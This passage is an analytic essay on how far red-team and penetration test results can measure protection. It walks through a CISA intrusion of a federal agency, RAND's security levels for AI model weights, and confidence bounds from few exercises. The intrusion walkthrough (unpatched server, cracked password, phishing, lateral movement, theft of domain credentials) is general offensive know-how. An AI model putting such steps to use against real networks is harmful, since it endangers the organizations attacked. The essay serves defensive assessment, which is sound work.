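# Red-team and penetration test results as statistical evidence of protection

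## What is a red-team exercise, and what does it report?

A red-team exercise is an attack that an organization commissions against itself. Outsiders or an internal team pursue a stated objective, such as taking control of the network or copying a guarded file, by targeting the organization's people, processes and systems. The organization usually tells very few of its defenders. By the early 1970s the US military was using teams of experts, then known as "tiger teams", to attack its shared computers. Companies and governments now routinely commission such attacks, and many treat the outcome as a sign of how secure they are. How much the outcome shows about their security depends on the kind of test and on what the testers recorded.

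### Kinds of test

Practitioners use the names for these tests loosely. In stricter usage, a penetration test is a search for exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of systems, such as a company's public website. In a red-team exercise, the testers have a goal instead of a list of systems, and they choose how to reach it. Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise in which the testers copy the documented methods of a particular kind of attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service. In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with a foothold, such as an ordinary employee's laptop and password, so the test measures only what happens after entry.

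| Test | Objective | Do the defenders know? | Typical length | Starting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Weaknesses in listed systems | Usually yes | Days to weeks | None, or accounts from the client |
| Red-team exercise | One stated goal | Usually only a few insiders | Weeks to months | Usually none |
| Adversary emulation | One stated goal, by a known attacker's methods | Usually only a few insiders | Weeks to months | Whatever that attacker would have |
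| Assumed-breach test | A goal within reach from inside | Varies | Days to weeks | A foothold |

What a result shows depends on the type of test. A penetration test may find forty flaws without showing whether an attacker could combine them without being detected. Success in an assumed-breach test does not show how hard it is to get in.

### One exercise from start to finish

An organization that commissions a red-team exercise first agrees with the testers on an objective and on rules of engagement, the written limits on what the testers may attack, by what means and for how long. A few people inside the organization, called trusted agents, know that the exercise is under way and can step in if it endangers real work.

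In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a red-team exercise against a large federal civilian agency under its SILENTSHIELD programme. The law lets CISA probe federal systems uninvited, with or without notice. The team imitated a state attacker. It aimed to take over the agency's domain (its centrally managed Windows accounts and machines) and to look for routes into other networks.

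The team first scanned the machines that the agency exposed to the internet and found a web server that lacked the patch for a known flaw in an Oracle product. The flaw let the team run its own code on a server behind the website. The team found old backup files there, readable by anyone, that contained the scrambled password of a privileged account, and it cracked the password with a common word list. That account and a second one, which a security scanner used, gave the team access to the whole section of the network that ran on Solaris, a Unix operating system.

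The team then got stuck because nothing it had found there would let it log in to the Windows side. Meanwhile, it had been preparing a phishing attack. It collected employees' names, worked out their email addresses and sent messages carrying malicious code to several people who often dealt with the public. One recipient triggered the code. The team used that person's workstation to reach an open file share, where a former employee had left a list of privileged accounts and their passwords, two of which had not been changed for more than eight years. It moved from server to server until it controlled a machine that domain administrators used, stole the session of an administrator who logged in, and copied the credentials of the entire domain. After meeting its objective, the team used one partner organization's accounts to get into a machine at a second partner.

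After five months, the team revealed itself to the security operations centre, the staff who watch for intrusions. As far as CISA could tell, the centre was not investigating the team's activity. The two groups then worked together on detection for three months. The published account lists 16 findings and the repairs that followed. The agency removed over 30 percent of its service accounts as unnecessary, changed most of the remaining passwords and rebuilt whole server clusters from scratch.

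### What gets written down

A typical report records the path that worked, the weaknesses along it, and what the defenders noticed. A summary can oversimplify the last of these. CISA's summary describes the team as "undetected" throughout the first phase, although the target agency's protective software had caught several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload, and staff did not always read the alerts. Solaris administrators also spent weeks investigating odd traffic without telling the operations centre, while the testers watched the investigation and reinstalled their tools elsewhere. Anyone who wanted the chance of detection at each step would need the testers' log, because the summary reduces these events to the word "undetected".

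Reports usually leave out the hours spent, the attempts that failed and the paths that nobody tried. CISA gives the length of its phases in calendar months, not hours of work. It describes "several" phishing targets and one success, which is too vague to calculate a success rate. It also judges that an attacker could likely have moved from Solaris into Windows by prolonged password guessing, but the team did not test this because it got into Windows another way.

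*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974), one of the earliest public reports, describes an Air Force attack on Multics, a time-sharing operating system that the Pentagon hoped to use for people with different security clearances on one machine. Karger and Schell tried to measure the effort spent on each flaw, dividing it into identifying the flaw, confirming it and writing convenient tools to exploit it. They had kept no records of this effort during the work, so the figures are later estimates, which they thought were somewhat high. The figures exclude two supporting tasks, one of which was reversing the system's password scrambling. Karger and Schell also complained that managers of penetrated systems rarely let the details out, which kept most such reports from the public.

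### Finding faults and measuring protection

A red-team exercise can be used to find faults for repair or to measure how well the organization would withstand an attack. The early literature focused more on repair. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues presented penetration testing as a cost-effective tool for improvement until better designs arrived. CISA's exercises are meant both to help defenders improve and to measure how long an intruder could stay in a network.

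The two aims call for different designs. To find faults quickly, a client should give the testers source code and documents, let them pursue whatever looks weakest, and fix serious holes at once. CISA's team told the trusted agents about the unpatched server soon after using it. This was plainly right, because exploit code became public about two weeks later and the agency took more than two weeks to apply the patch. But such a warning changes the system in the middle of the test. Later the team deliberately used a wider range of tools, often cruder ones, to provoke a reaction. This is good training, but it makes the period before discovery hard to interpret. Because the team ended that period itself, the exercise shows only that this intruder could have stayed longer than five months.

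To measure how well a system is protected, testers would fix the attacker's resources and the stopping point in advance, log every attempt, leave the system unchanged until the end and then, ideally, repeat the attack. This is a slow way to find faults, since the second and third runs might well exploit the same fault as the first.

A red-team exercise can find faults without measuring how secure a system is, as Karger and Schell's work on Multics shows. They did not look for more than one vulnerability in each area of security, and they left some major parts of the system, such as process management, unexamined. Their count is therefore a minimum and cannot be meaningfully compared with another system's. They did judge Multics significantly better than its contemporaries, but they based this on its design, since they had broken into it with little effort. Karger and Schell (2002) recall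 in *Thirty Years Later* that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had declined to improve the system's security because it thought Multics secure enough, and the Air Force wanted evidence to the contrary. Honeywell later issued a press release saying that the Air Force had found some problems, that they were all fixed and that the Air Force now "certified" Multics. This was false, and it treated the repair of known faults as evidence of the system's overall security, which nobody had measured.

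Fixing the flaws that an exercise finds also makes its result out of date. After the federal agency rebuilt its servers and changed its passwords, CISA's success no longer described the agency's network. The new network was presumably more secure, but the exercise did not measure by how much. A good record against familiar testers can mislead too. The agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that worked in particular ways, and CISA's unfamiliar methods got past nearly all their detections.

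### The tiger-team warning

Karger and Schell wrote in 1974 that a tiger team "can only show the existence of vulnerabilities but cannot prove their non-existence". To prove that a system has none, a team would have to rule out every possible attack, including those it lacks the skill, time or imagination to try. Karger and Schell concluded that assurance had to come from how a system is built. They wanted a "reference monitor", a component that checks every access to data, that no program can tamper with or bypass, and that is small enough to be proved correct.

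They also ran something close to an experiment on this point. During the project they planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the development copy of a newer version of Multics. It was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have activated it. Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon without noticing. The 1974 report hinted that it was there, but nobody found it until about a year later, when auditors at General Motors came across an odd error message during an intensive audit. A single flaw hidden by experts cannot give a general rate at which flaws are missed, but the case is valuable because the people who planted the flaw knew it was there, whereas nobody knows whether an ordinary test that finds nothing has missed something.

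Schell described the threat to a wider military audience in *Computer Security*, a 1979 essay later reprinted (Schell, 2013). It opens with an imagined KGB briefing in which the speaker calls the penetration of American computers the greatest intelligence breakthrough since the code-breaking of the Second World War. A spy who succeeds in this way keeps quiet, so the absence of known breaches is no better proof of security than a penetration test that finds nothing.

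The warning is about proof, but if a capable team tries hard and fails to get past the defenses, that may still give some reason for confidence, and how much is a matter of probability.

### Model weights and RAND's levels

AI companies face the question particularly over their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what a model can do. Weights are expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief with a copy of the weights, the model's architecture and enough hardware to run it can use the model for much less, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

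RAND, an American research organization, sorted possible thieves into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to research know-how as well. The definitions describe operations roughly comparable to the following.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
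|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access, except for insiders |
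| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and interception |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

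The budget covers a single operation and does not include infrastructure. RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, although an insider has far less money and skill but starts with real access. The top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations that matter most to them.

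Against these attackers RAND set five security levels. Each describes a system by the operations it should stop.

| Level | RAND's wording | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | OC1 |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | OC2 |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | OC3 |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | OC4 |
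| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" | OC5 |

RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. The list includes red-teaming from SL2 upwards. A laboratory can install everything on the SL3 list and still lose its weights, in which case it meets the benchmark for SL3 but not the definition. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed on the measures for the two lowest levels. They disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

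In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from a non-profit task force that works with the leading laboratories, assumes the same attacker as RAND did, with a thousand people and a billion dollars.

The levels are claims about what would happen in an attack, so staging an attack is the obvious way to check them, especially where expert opinion is so divided. But the definitions don't include numbers for "likely" or "most", so before testing a claim to SL3, someone has to decide whether it means that 60 out of 100 such attacks would fail, or 99.

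## How does a test result bear on the probability of a breach?

If 60 out of 100 attacks of a given strength would fail, an attack of that strength has a 40 percent probability of success, conditional on somebody mounting it. A red-team exercise gives evidence about this conditional probability, since the organization commissions the attack. But the owner of a secret usually wants to know the chance that somebody will steal it in the coming year, which also depends on how often people try.

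### From one attack to a year of attacks

To combine the frequency of attacks with their chance of success, we can sort possible attackers into classes, such as RAND's five. Let λᵢ (lambda) be the average number of attacks a year from class i, and pᵢ the chance that one such attack succeeds. Class i succeeds λᵢpᵢ times a year on average, and the sum over all classes, Σ λᵢpᵢ, is the expected number of breaches in a year.

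To turn this into the chance of at least one breach, divide the year into n short, equal intervals. The chance of a breach in any one interval is about Σ λᵢpᵢ / n, so the chance of getting through all n intervals without a breach is about (1 − Σ λᵢpᵢ / n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−Σ λᵢpᵢ). Therefore:

P(breach in a year) = 1 − exp(−Σ λᵢpᵢ)

Here are two invented organizations, each facing a single class of attacker.

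| | Attacks a year (λ) | Success per attack (p) | Expected breaches a year (λp) | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organization A | 0.02, or one every fifty years | 0.9 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Organization B | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 78% |

A red team that matched these attackers would nearly always break into A and usually fail against B, yet B is more than forty times as likely to suffer a breach this year. A red-team exercise helps estimate one pᵢ but not any λ.

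Suppose that B also faces A's rare but skilled attackers. Its yearly risk rises from 77.7 to 78.1 percent. A red team that imitated only the skilled attackers would report a 90 percent success rate, but shutting them out completely would lower B's risk by less than half a percentage point. The repairs might still be worth making, because the formula does not include the damage a breach causes, and the skilled attackers may take the most valuable files.

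The formula assumes that attacks arrive independently, at constant rates, and that p stays the same all year. Real attacks break all of these assumptions. An attacker who fails may come back knowing more, and a newly discovered flaw in a popular product raises both λ and p for thousands of organizations at once. Some organizations are also attacked far more often than others. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, found that businesses that had been victims of cyber crime suffered a mean of 19 crimes each over twelve months, but a median of three. If all the victims faced the same constant rate, the mean and median would be nearly equal.

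When breach rates vary among organizations, a smaller share of them suffer a breach than if all had the same average rate. If half of a group averages three breaches a year per organization and the other half averages none, the overall average is 1.5, the same as for organization B. About 48 percent of the group will suffer a breach in a year, compared with 78 percent if every organization's rate were 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to a single organization that thinks its own rate is equally likely to be three or zero.

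### Matching the test to the rate

Some practitioners already use test results in calculations of this kind. FAIR, a widely used method for estimating cyber risk in money, has a term called vulnerability, the probability that a "threat event" leads to a loss. Praetorian, a company that sells security testing, recommends in its *CTEM Risk Quantification eBook* (2026) estimating this term partly from red-team exercises and penetration tests, because real incidents are usually too rare to calculate with. The eBook defines a threat event as one in which an attacker has already exploited some weakness. The probability of a loss after that point is higher than the probability that an attack succeeds from the start, so it should be applied only to attacks that get that far.

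The rate λ and the probability p must refer to the same event. CISA's 2023 attack on a federal agency was one campaign that included several phishing emails. Counting emails instead of campaigns gives a higher λ and a lower p. Either count can give the right yearly risk, but multiplying the number of emails by the success rate of campaigns would greatly overstate it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example for ransomware attacks on small firms before attackers had useful AI. The example assumes 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which comes to $102 million a year. If those 2,000 attacks were spread over 100,000 such firms, each firm would be attacked once in fifty years on average, and its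 yearly risk of a successful attack would be about 0.13 percent.

They also asked nine security experts how AI would change each of these inputs. The experts' answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and of attempts, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. But a factor's contribution to the uncertainty of a product depends on the ratio between its high and low estimates, and by that measure the success probability can be less certain than the quantities. When Murray and colleagues had language models play the experts for the same ransomware case, with attackers using current AI, the middle 90 percent of estimates for the success probability ran from 0.4 to 15 percent, a factor of 34. The factor was 16 for the number of groups and 8 for the number of attempts by each group. A red-team exercise can therefore remove a good deal of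 uncertainty from the product, even though it does not reduce the uncertainty about λ.

### Frequent red-team success and rare reported breaches

Skilled red teams usually reach their objective, but most organizations do not report a serious breach in a given year. A DSIT survey found that 43 percent of British businesses, and 69 percent of large ones, had noticed a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, but those figures include failed attempts, and most of the incidents were phishing. Only 1 percent of businesses, and 3 percent of large ones, said that outsiders had gained unauthorized access to their files or networks. The survey covered 155 large businesses, so the 3 percent represents only a few firms.

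Breach rates are also low in insurance and incident records. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses a breach frequency of about 1.5 percent for information firms, drawn from a data set of 12,000 cyber events. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on security measures, cites a claim frequency of 0.12 percent across all organizations from the insurer At-Bay. An event becomes a claim only if the firm is insured and reports a loss, so claims should be rarer than intrusions.

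The formula can reconcile these figures with red-team results. If 3 percent of large businesses suffer an intrusion in a year, the expected number is about 0.03 per business, so skilled attackers who succeed 90 percent of the time must attack each business about once in thirty years on average. Most of the attacks that businesses notice belong to another class, with a very high λ and a very low p. A firm can therefore block thousands of phishing emails and still have little chance against a team that spends months attacking it.

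Undetected intrusions could change this estimate a great deal. A survey would probably miss a real spy who stayed hidden as long as CISA's team did. If victims notice only one intrusion in ten, the 3 percent becomes 30 percent, and skilled attacks occur about every two and a half years. So a low reported rate may mean few attacks or poor detection. A red-team exercise can help tell which, because it also tests detection. Red teams may also be stronger or weaker than the attackers a firm faces, which would change p.

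### Do tests predict breaches?

One could check directly, without the formula, whether organizations that do well in tests later suffer fewer breaches. This is difficult mainly because some organizations are attacked more often than others. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a 2021 review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, separate the threat an organization faces, its exposure and its security. They show that simple correlations can make security look harmful, with higher spending or more updating associated with more compromises. A bank may spend heavily because criminals attack it constantly, and still suffer more breaches than a firm that criminals rarely attack. When studies account for threat and exposure, security does help explain which organizations are compromised, especially if the studies measure security in several ways.

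A company's size can explain far more of the variation in security outcomes than measures of its security do. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a study of web hosting companies in which the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. The paper reviews 18 studies, 11 of them from industry and none of them randomized trials, and finds the most consistent evidence for reducing the number of exposed systems and for patching quickly.

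Insurance brokers have the best data on outcomes. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (Marsh McLennan, 2023) matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it divided the chance of an incident among firms without the measure by the chance among firms with it, so a ratio above 1 favours the measure. The ratio was 1.76 for sending staff mock phishing emails, a simple kind of test, at least once a year.

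The analysts examined each measure separately, so the ratios also reflect every other difference between the two groups of firms. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that enforces secure settings, but 96 percent of firms had it, and the few without it probably lacked many other protections too. Requiring a second proof of identity for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which taken literally would mean that the extra check makes incidents more likely. Firms that required the check for administrators, remote logins and sensitive data together had a ratio of 1.44.

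A later study of thousands of organizations addressed the question more directly. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organizations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to suffer a material cyber event. The rehearsals included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that firms running red-team tests also had better outcomes, and that penetration testing was among the more effective practices for managing vulnerabilities. It gives no separate figure for either.

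Even if rehearsals caused the whole 13 percent difference, they would lower a yearly risk of 3 percent to about 2.6 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because well-run firms rehearse and also do many other things well. It could be larger if attackers favour the firms that rehearse. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) gives a third possibility, that exercises expose gaps and so lead to improvements across the security programme.

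These studies record whether a firm runs tests, not how the tests turned out. They may show that testing is worth paying for, but they cannot show that a firm whose red team failed to break in is safer than one whose red team succeeded. That comparison is difficult because firms repair the weaknesses that testers find. If testers break easily into one firm and fail at another, and the first firm then fixes everything they found, the two firms may suffer equally few breaches afterwards. The test results would then seem to have predicted nothing, even though they were accurate at the time.

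*Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) relates a measured level of security to incidents, though without red teams. In 15 organizations, incidents fell by 35 percent on average after security improvements, and they tended to fall more where an exposure score had improved more. The correlation was 0.75, but with so few organizations, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.39 to 0.91. Incidents fell by only 4 to 9 percent in four financial organizations, which probably had strong security to begin with.

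A study of red-team results could borrow its design from research on company audits. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) uses yearly reports from 2005 to 2015 to test whether the statements American law requires on a company's internal controls help predict later breaches. A study of red-team results would need a similar panel, with a record of the attackers' resources, the outcome and the repairs. This panel would be hard to assemble because companies usually keep red-team reports secret, whereas they must file their audit statements publicly.

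### One operation or many

The difference between one attack and a year of attacks also affects how to read RAND's report on model weights. RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a laboratory and, with experts' help, scored each from 1 to 5 on its feasibility for each class of attacker. According to the report, a score roughly represents the chance that a single operation using that method succeeds, and the chance that at least one succeeds is higher if many operations are likely.

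The scores differ from a red team's success rate in several ways. RAND assumes the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. It counts a method as successful if the method directly helps the attacker get closer to stealing the weights, even if the attacker needs other methods to finish the theft. RAND also factors in the attacker's willingness to use the method, given its cost and risk. A red team cannot measure this willingness, because its client pays it to attack and protects it from prosecution.

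The warning about repeated attempts also applies to the security levels, which don't account for how often anyone will attack. Suppose a laboratory would defeat 90 percent of OC4 operations, which seems a fair reading of "most" in the definition of SL4. If a leading state aimed ten of its hundred or more yearly OC4 operations at this laboratory, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

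But the outcomes might not be independent. The 90 percent could instead mean a one-in-ten chance that the laboratory has an opening every competent team would find. Ten operations would then carry the same 10 percent risk as one. The truth probably lies between these extremes, and a single exercise cannot show where. Testing the same unchanged system with several teams that don't share what they learned would give some indication of how independent the outcomes are.

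### The rate of top-priority state attacks

Nobody has data from which to estimate λ for an OC5 operation against one AI laboratory. RAND writes that even the most advanced states run such operations infrequently, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of those they knew of had never become public. The closest figure to a count that RAND cites comes from a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which includes operations of every size against every kind of target.

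Suppose that a rival state ran 231 operations a year and that half of those aimed at a particular laboratory would succeed. If one in a hundred operations targeted the laboratory, its yearly risk of a breach would be about 68 percent. If one in ten thousand did, the risk would be about 1 percent. Both shares are guesses, and no red-team result could help to choose between them.

λ is also an awkward quantity for an attack of this kind. Criminals who scan the internet for weak systems come close to a random stream of attacks. A top-priority operation follows from a government's decision, and may then run for years. It makes more sense to ask how likely the government is to commit itself over some period, say the three years in which a model is worth stealing. If that probability is q, and p is the chance that the whole operation succeeds, the probability of theft by that government is q ×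 p. The value of q is a judgement about politics and about what the weights are worth, so intelligence analysts are better placed to estimate it than security testers.

The probability of an attempt, q, also depends on the probability that it would succeed, p. A government that expects an easy theft is more likely to attempt it, and one that expects to fail may target a less secure competitor instead. Better security can therefore reduce the risk by making an attempt both less likely and less likely to succeed, although a sufficiently valuable model might attract an attack even if success were unlikely.

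A laboratory that cannot estimate q can assume that the attack will come and set q to 1. The probability of theft is then p, which RAND's levels describe and a red-team exercise can help estimate. This assumption probably overstates the danger from any one government, but it removes the need to guess at intentions. The laboratory must still estimate p from the few exercises it can afford.

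## How much can a few exercises show?

Suppose a laboratory commissions three exercises, and all three teams fail to reach the model weights. The simplest analysis treats the exercises as independent trials in which every attack has the same chance p of success. Real exercises break these assumptions, mostly in ways that weaken the evidence, so this analysis gives roughly the most that a clean record can show.

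### When every team fails

If an attack succeeds with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p, and n independent attacks all fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes that outcome unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce the clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper limit is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

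3/n is a good approximation for more than about ten trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

| Exercises, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on p, 95% confidence | Approximation 3/n | Upper limit on p, 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Useless | 80% |
| 2 | 78% | Useless | 55% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 42% |
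| 5 | 45% | 60% | 28% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 15% |
| 14 | 19% | 21% | 11% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 0.54% |

After three clean exercises, p could still be as high as 63 percent. A laboratory that would lose its weights to 63 out of 100 such attacks has a one-in-twenty chance of three clean exercises in a row. It takes 14 clean exercises to show that p is below 20 percent, 29 to show that it is below 10 percent, and 59 to show that it is below 5 percent. Fourteen exercises as long as CISA's five-month intrusion, run one after another, would take almost six years.

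If "likely" in RAND's definition of SL3 means that 60 out of 100 attacks would fail, six exercises with no successful attack are enough to show it. If it means 99 out of 100, the laboratory needs 299. Automated attackers may make some kinds of trial cheap enough to repeat that many times, and a laboratory could also test each layer of its defences separately and combine the bounds.

Engineers who assess safety software face the same calculation, with a malfunction in place of a successful attack. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95 percent confidence usually means there would be at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test if the true failure rate were worse than the limit. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit, because that probability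 would depend on what else the assessor knows. In one of their examples, the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station has a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing this with 99 percent confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 tests. Nobody can commission that many red-team exercises, although a computer can run that many simulated demands.

If one attack succeeds, showing that p is below 20 percent takes 22 exercises instead of 14, and showing that it is below 10 percent takes 46 instead of 29.

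### Covert tests of federal guards

Covert tests of building guards are much quicker than red-team exercises, so one agency can run dozens. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes 27 such tests at federal buildings in *Federal Protective Service* (2025). GAO investigators packed a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife in a bag among ordinary belongings and tried to bring it inside. Contract guards caught the item 14 times and missed it 13 times.

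With 13 successes in 27 trials, the estimated chance of getting an item past the guards is 48 percent, and an exact 95 percent interval runs from 29 to 68 percent. If the true chance were at the lower end, 13 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, as would 13 or fewer if it were at the upper end. Even after 27 trials, the share of such items that the guards miss could be anywhere from under a third to about two thirds.

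This interval assumes 27 independent trials, but GAO visited only 14 buildings and tested 12 of them more than once, to try different items. Two tests at one entrance may involve the same guards, training and scanner. If tests at the same building always had the same outcome, the sample would amount to 14 trials, and 7 successes in 14 would give an interval from 23 to 77 percent. The interval also does not account for GAO choosing the buildings for variety rather than at random. GAO warns that the sample cannot represent the roughly 2,500 facilities with contract guards.

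The Federal Protective Service, which oversees the guards, runs its own covert tests. Guards missed about half of the items in the 488 usable records from 2020 to 2023. A sample of that size would have an interval of only about 45 to 55 percent. But GAO had to discard another 41 records, and it found that staff had marked similar outcomes as a pass in some cases and a fail in others. More trials reduce error from chance but not error from bad records. In 2010, GAO reported that guards caught the item in 18 of 53 tests by the service. The guards may have improved since then, or the later items may have been easier to spot.

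When every attack succeeds, the zero-success formula applies in reverse and gives a lower limit on p of 0.05^(1/n). Three successes in three trials show only that p is at least 37 percent. GAO's *Facility Security* (2026) reports that investigators carried a prohibited weapon into 30 Department of Veterans Affairs medical facilities. Staff never detected it, although two of the facilities had metal detectors. This result puts p at 90 percent or more for similar attackers at similar facilities.

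### Starting from a prior belief

The bound from one or two exercises rules out almost no values of p, but an organization usually knows something before it tests. It may know that skilled teams nearly always break into other organizations, or that its own engineers were unusually careful. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of p before the test, and updates it with the results.

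A beta distribution makes the prior easy to update. A Beta(a, b) prior has an average of a/(a + b), and after s successful attacks and f failed ones it becomes Beta(a + s, b + f). So a and b work like counts of successful and failed attacks the assessor has already seen. The table shows the average value of p that each of three invented assessors expects.

| Assessor | Before testing | After 1 clean exercise | After 2 | After 14 | After 59 |
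|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 82% | 75% | 38% | 13% |
| No opinion, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 33% | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| Optimist, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 1.4% |

After two exercises in which the attack failed, the pessimist still expects three attacks in four to succeed, and the optimist expects one in twelve. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence. If the attack in the first exercise had succeeded, the three estimates would have moved to 91, 67 and 18 percent after that exercise. With so few exercises, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, so an organization that publishes the estimate should publish the prior with it.

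Assessors can expect the same failure rate on average and still have different priors. Salako and Zhao compare three assessors who all expect a failure rate of one in 10,000. Because their priors have different shapes, the probability they assign to the true rate being no worse than that ranges from 60 to 83 percent.

A cautious assessor can avoid choosing a full prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask the assessor only for a few probabilities that the evidence can justify, and calculate with the least favourable prior that fits them. In one example, an assessor wants a 99 percent probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. This takes 4,602 tests without a failure under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and 46,861 under the least favourable prior.

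### Repeated attacks by similar teams

If one team attacks the same network three times with the same tools, it will probably get the same result three times. The second and third exercises then add little. Salako and Zhao describe this with a model that has two numbers, the overall chance of success p and the chance r that one success directly follows another. When r equals p, the trials are independent. In general, the chance that n attacks in a row all fail is:

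(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

For the same 14 clean exercises, the upper limit on p would be 19 percent if they were independent. If r is 80 percent, the limit rises to 46 percent, about the same as for five clean independent exercises. If r is 100 percent, the formula reduces to 1 − p for any number of trials, so 14 clean exercises provide no more evidence than one.

Nobody will know r after a handful of exercises, and even suspecting a correlation can matter. Salako and Zhao consider assessors who see a 5 percent chance that test outcomes are positively correlated, and again take the least favourable prior. As clean tests accumulate, the assessors' confidence that the software meets its target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record starts to look like the product of a test that cannot fail, perhaps because the inputs are too easy or the checking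 program is broken. Their examples involve tens of thousands of software tests, but a security manager should have the same suspicion about a red team that never gets in, since the team may lack skill or the rules of engagement may exclude the one route that works.

Hiring different teams should reduce the correlation, though not to zero, since many testers learn from the same courses and use the same tools.

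### Repairs between exercises

Organizations normally repair what a red team exploited before they test again, so the results come from different systems. Suppose a team breaks in, the organization fixes the hole, and the next 14 teams fail. An analyst might naturally discard the success, because that hole no longer exists, and report an upper limit of 19 percent.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more cautious rule, which Littlewood and Wright proposed for safety software in 1997. The assessor keeps the failure in the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing. One successful attack in 15 exercises gives an upper limit of 28 percent, and the organization needs seven more clean exercises to get below 20 percent. In the software example with a uniform prior, a single failure raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229.

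This rule probably understates the benefit of a good repair, but discarding failures can be much more misleading. If an organization's repairs never help, so that every attack has a 50 percent chance of success, it can commission up to ten exercises, restart the count after each successful attack and still have a 51 percent chance of getting three clean exercises in a row. If it stopped there, anyone who saw only the last three would not know how many came before. The rule is cautious only if the repair and any other changes did not make the system worse.

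### Routes that nobody tried

A red team chooses its own route and usually stops looking once it finds one that works, as CISA's did after phishing got it into the agency's Windows network. A red team's success is evidence about the weakest route it found.

How much a failed attack shows depends on coverage, the share of the possible routes that the team examined properly. Suppose an organization thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its network has an opening a real attacker could use. If the red team had a 50 percent chance of finding such an opening, an exercise that finds nothing lowers the probability of an opening from 80 to 67 percent. If the team had a 90 percent chance, the probability falls to 29 percent. Three such exercises by teams that search independently, each with a 50 percent chance, lower it to 33 percent. If all three teams search in exactly the same places, it stays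 at 67 percent.

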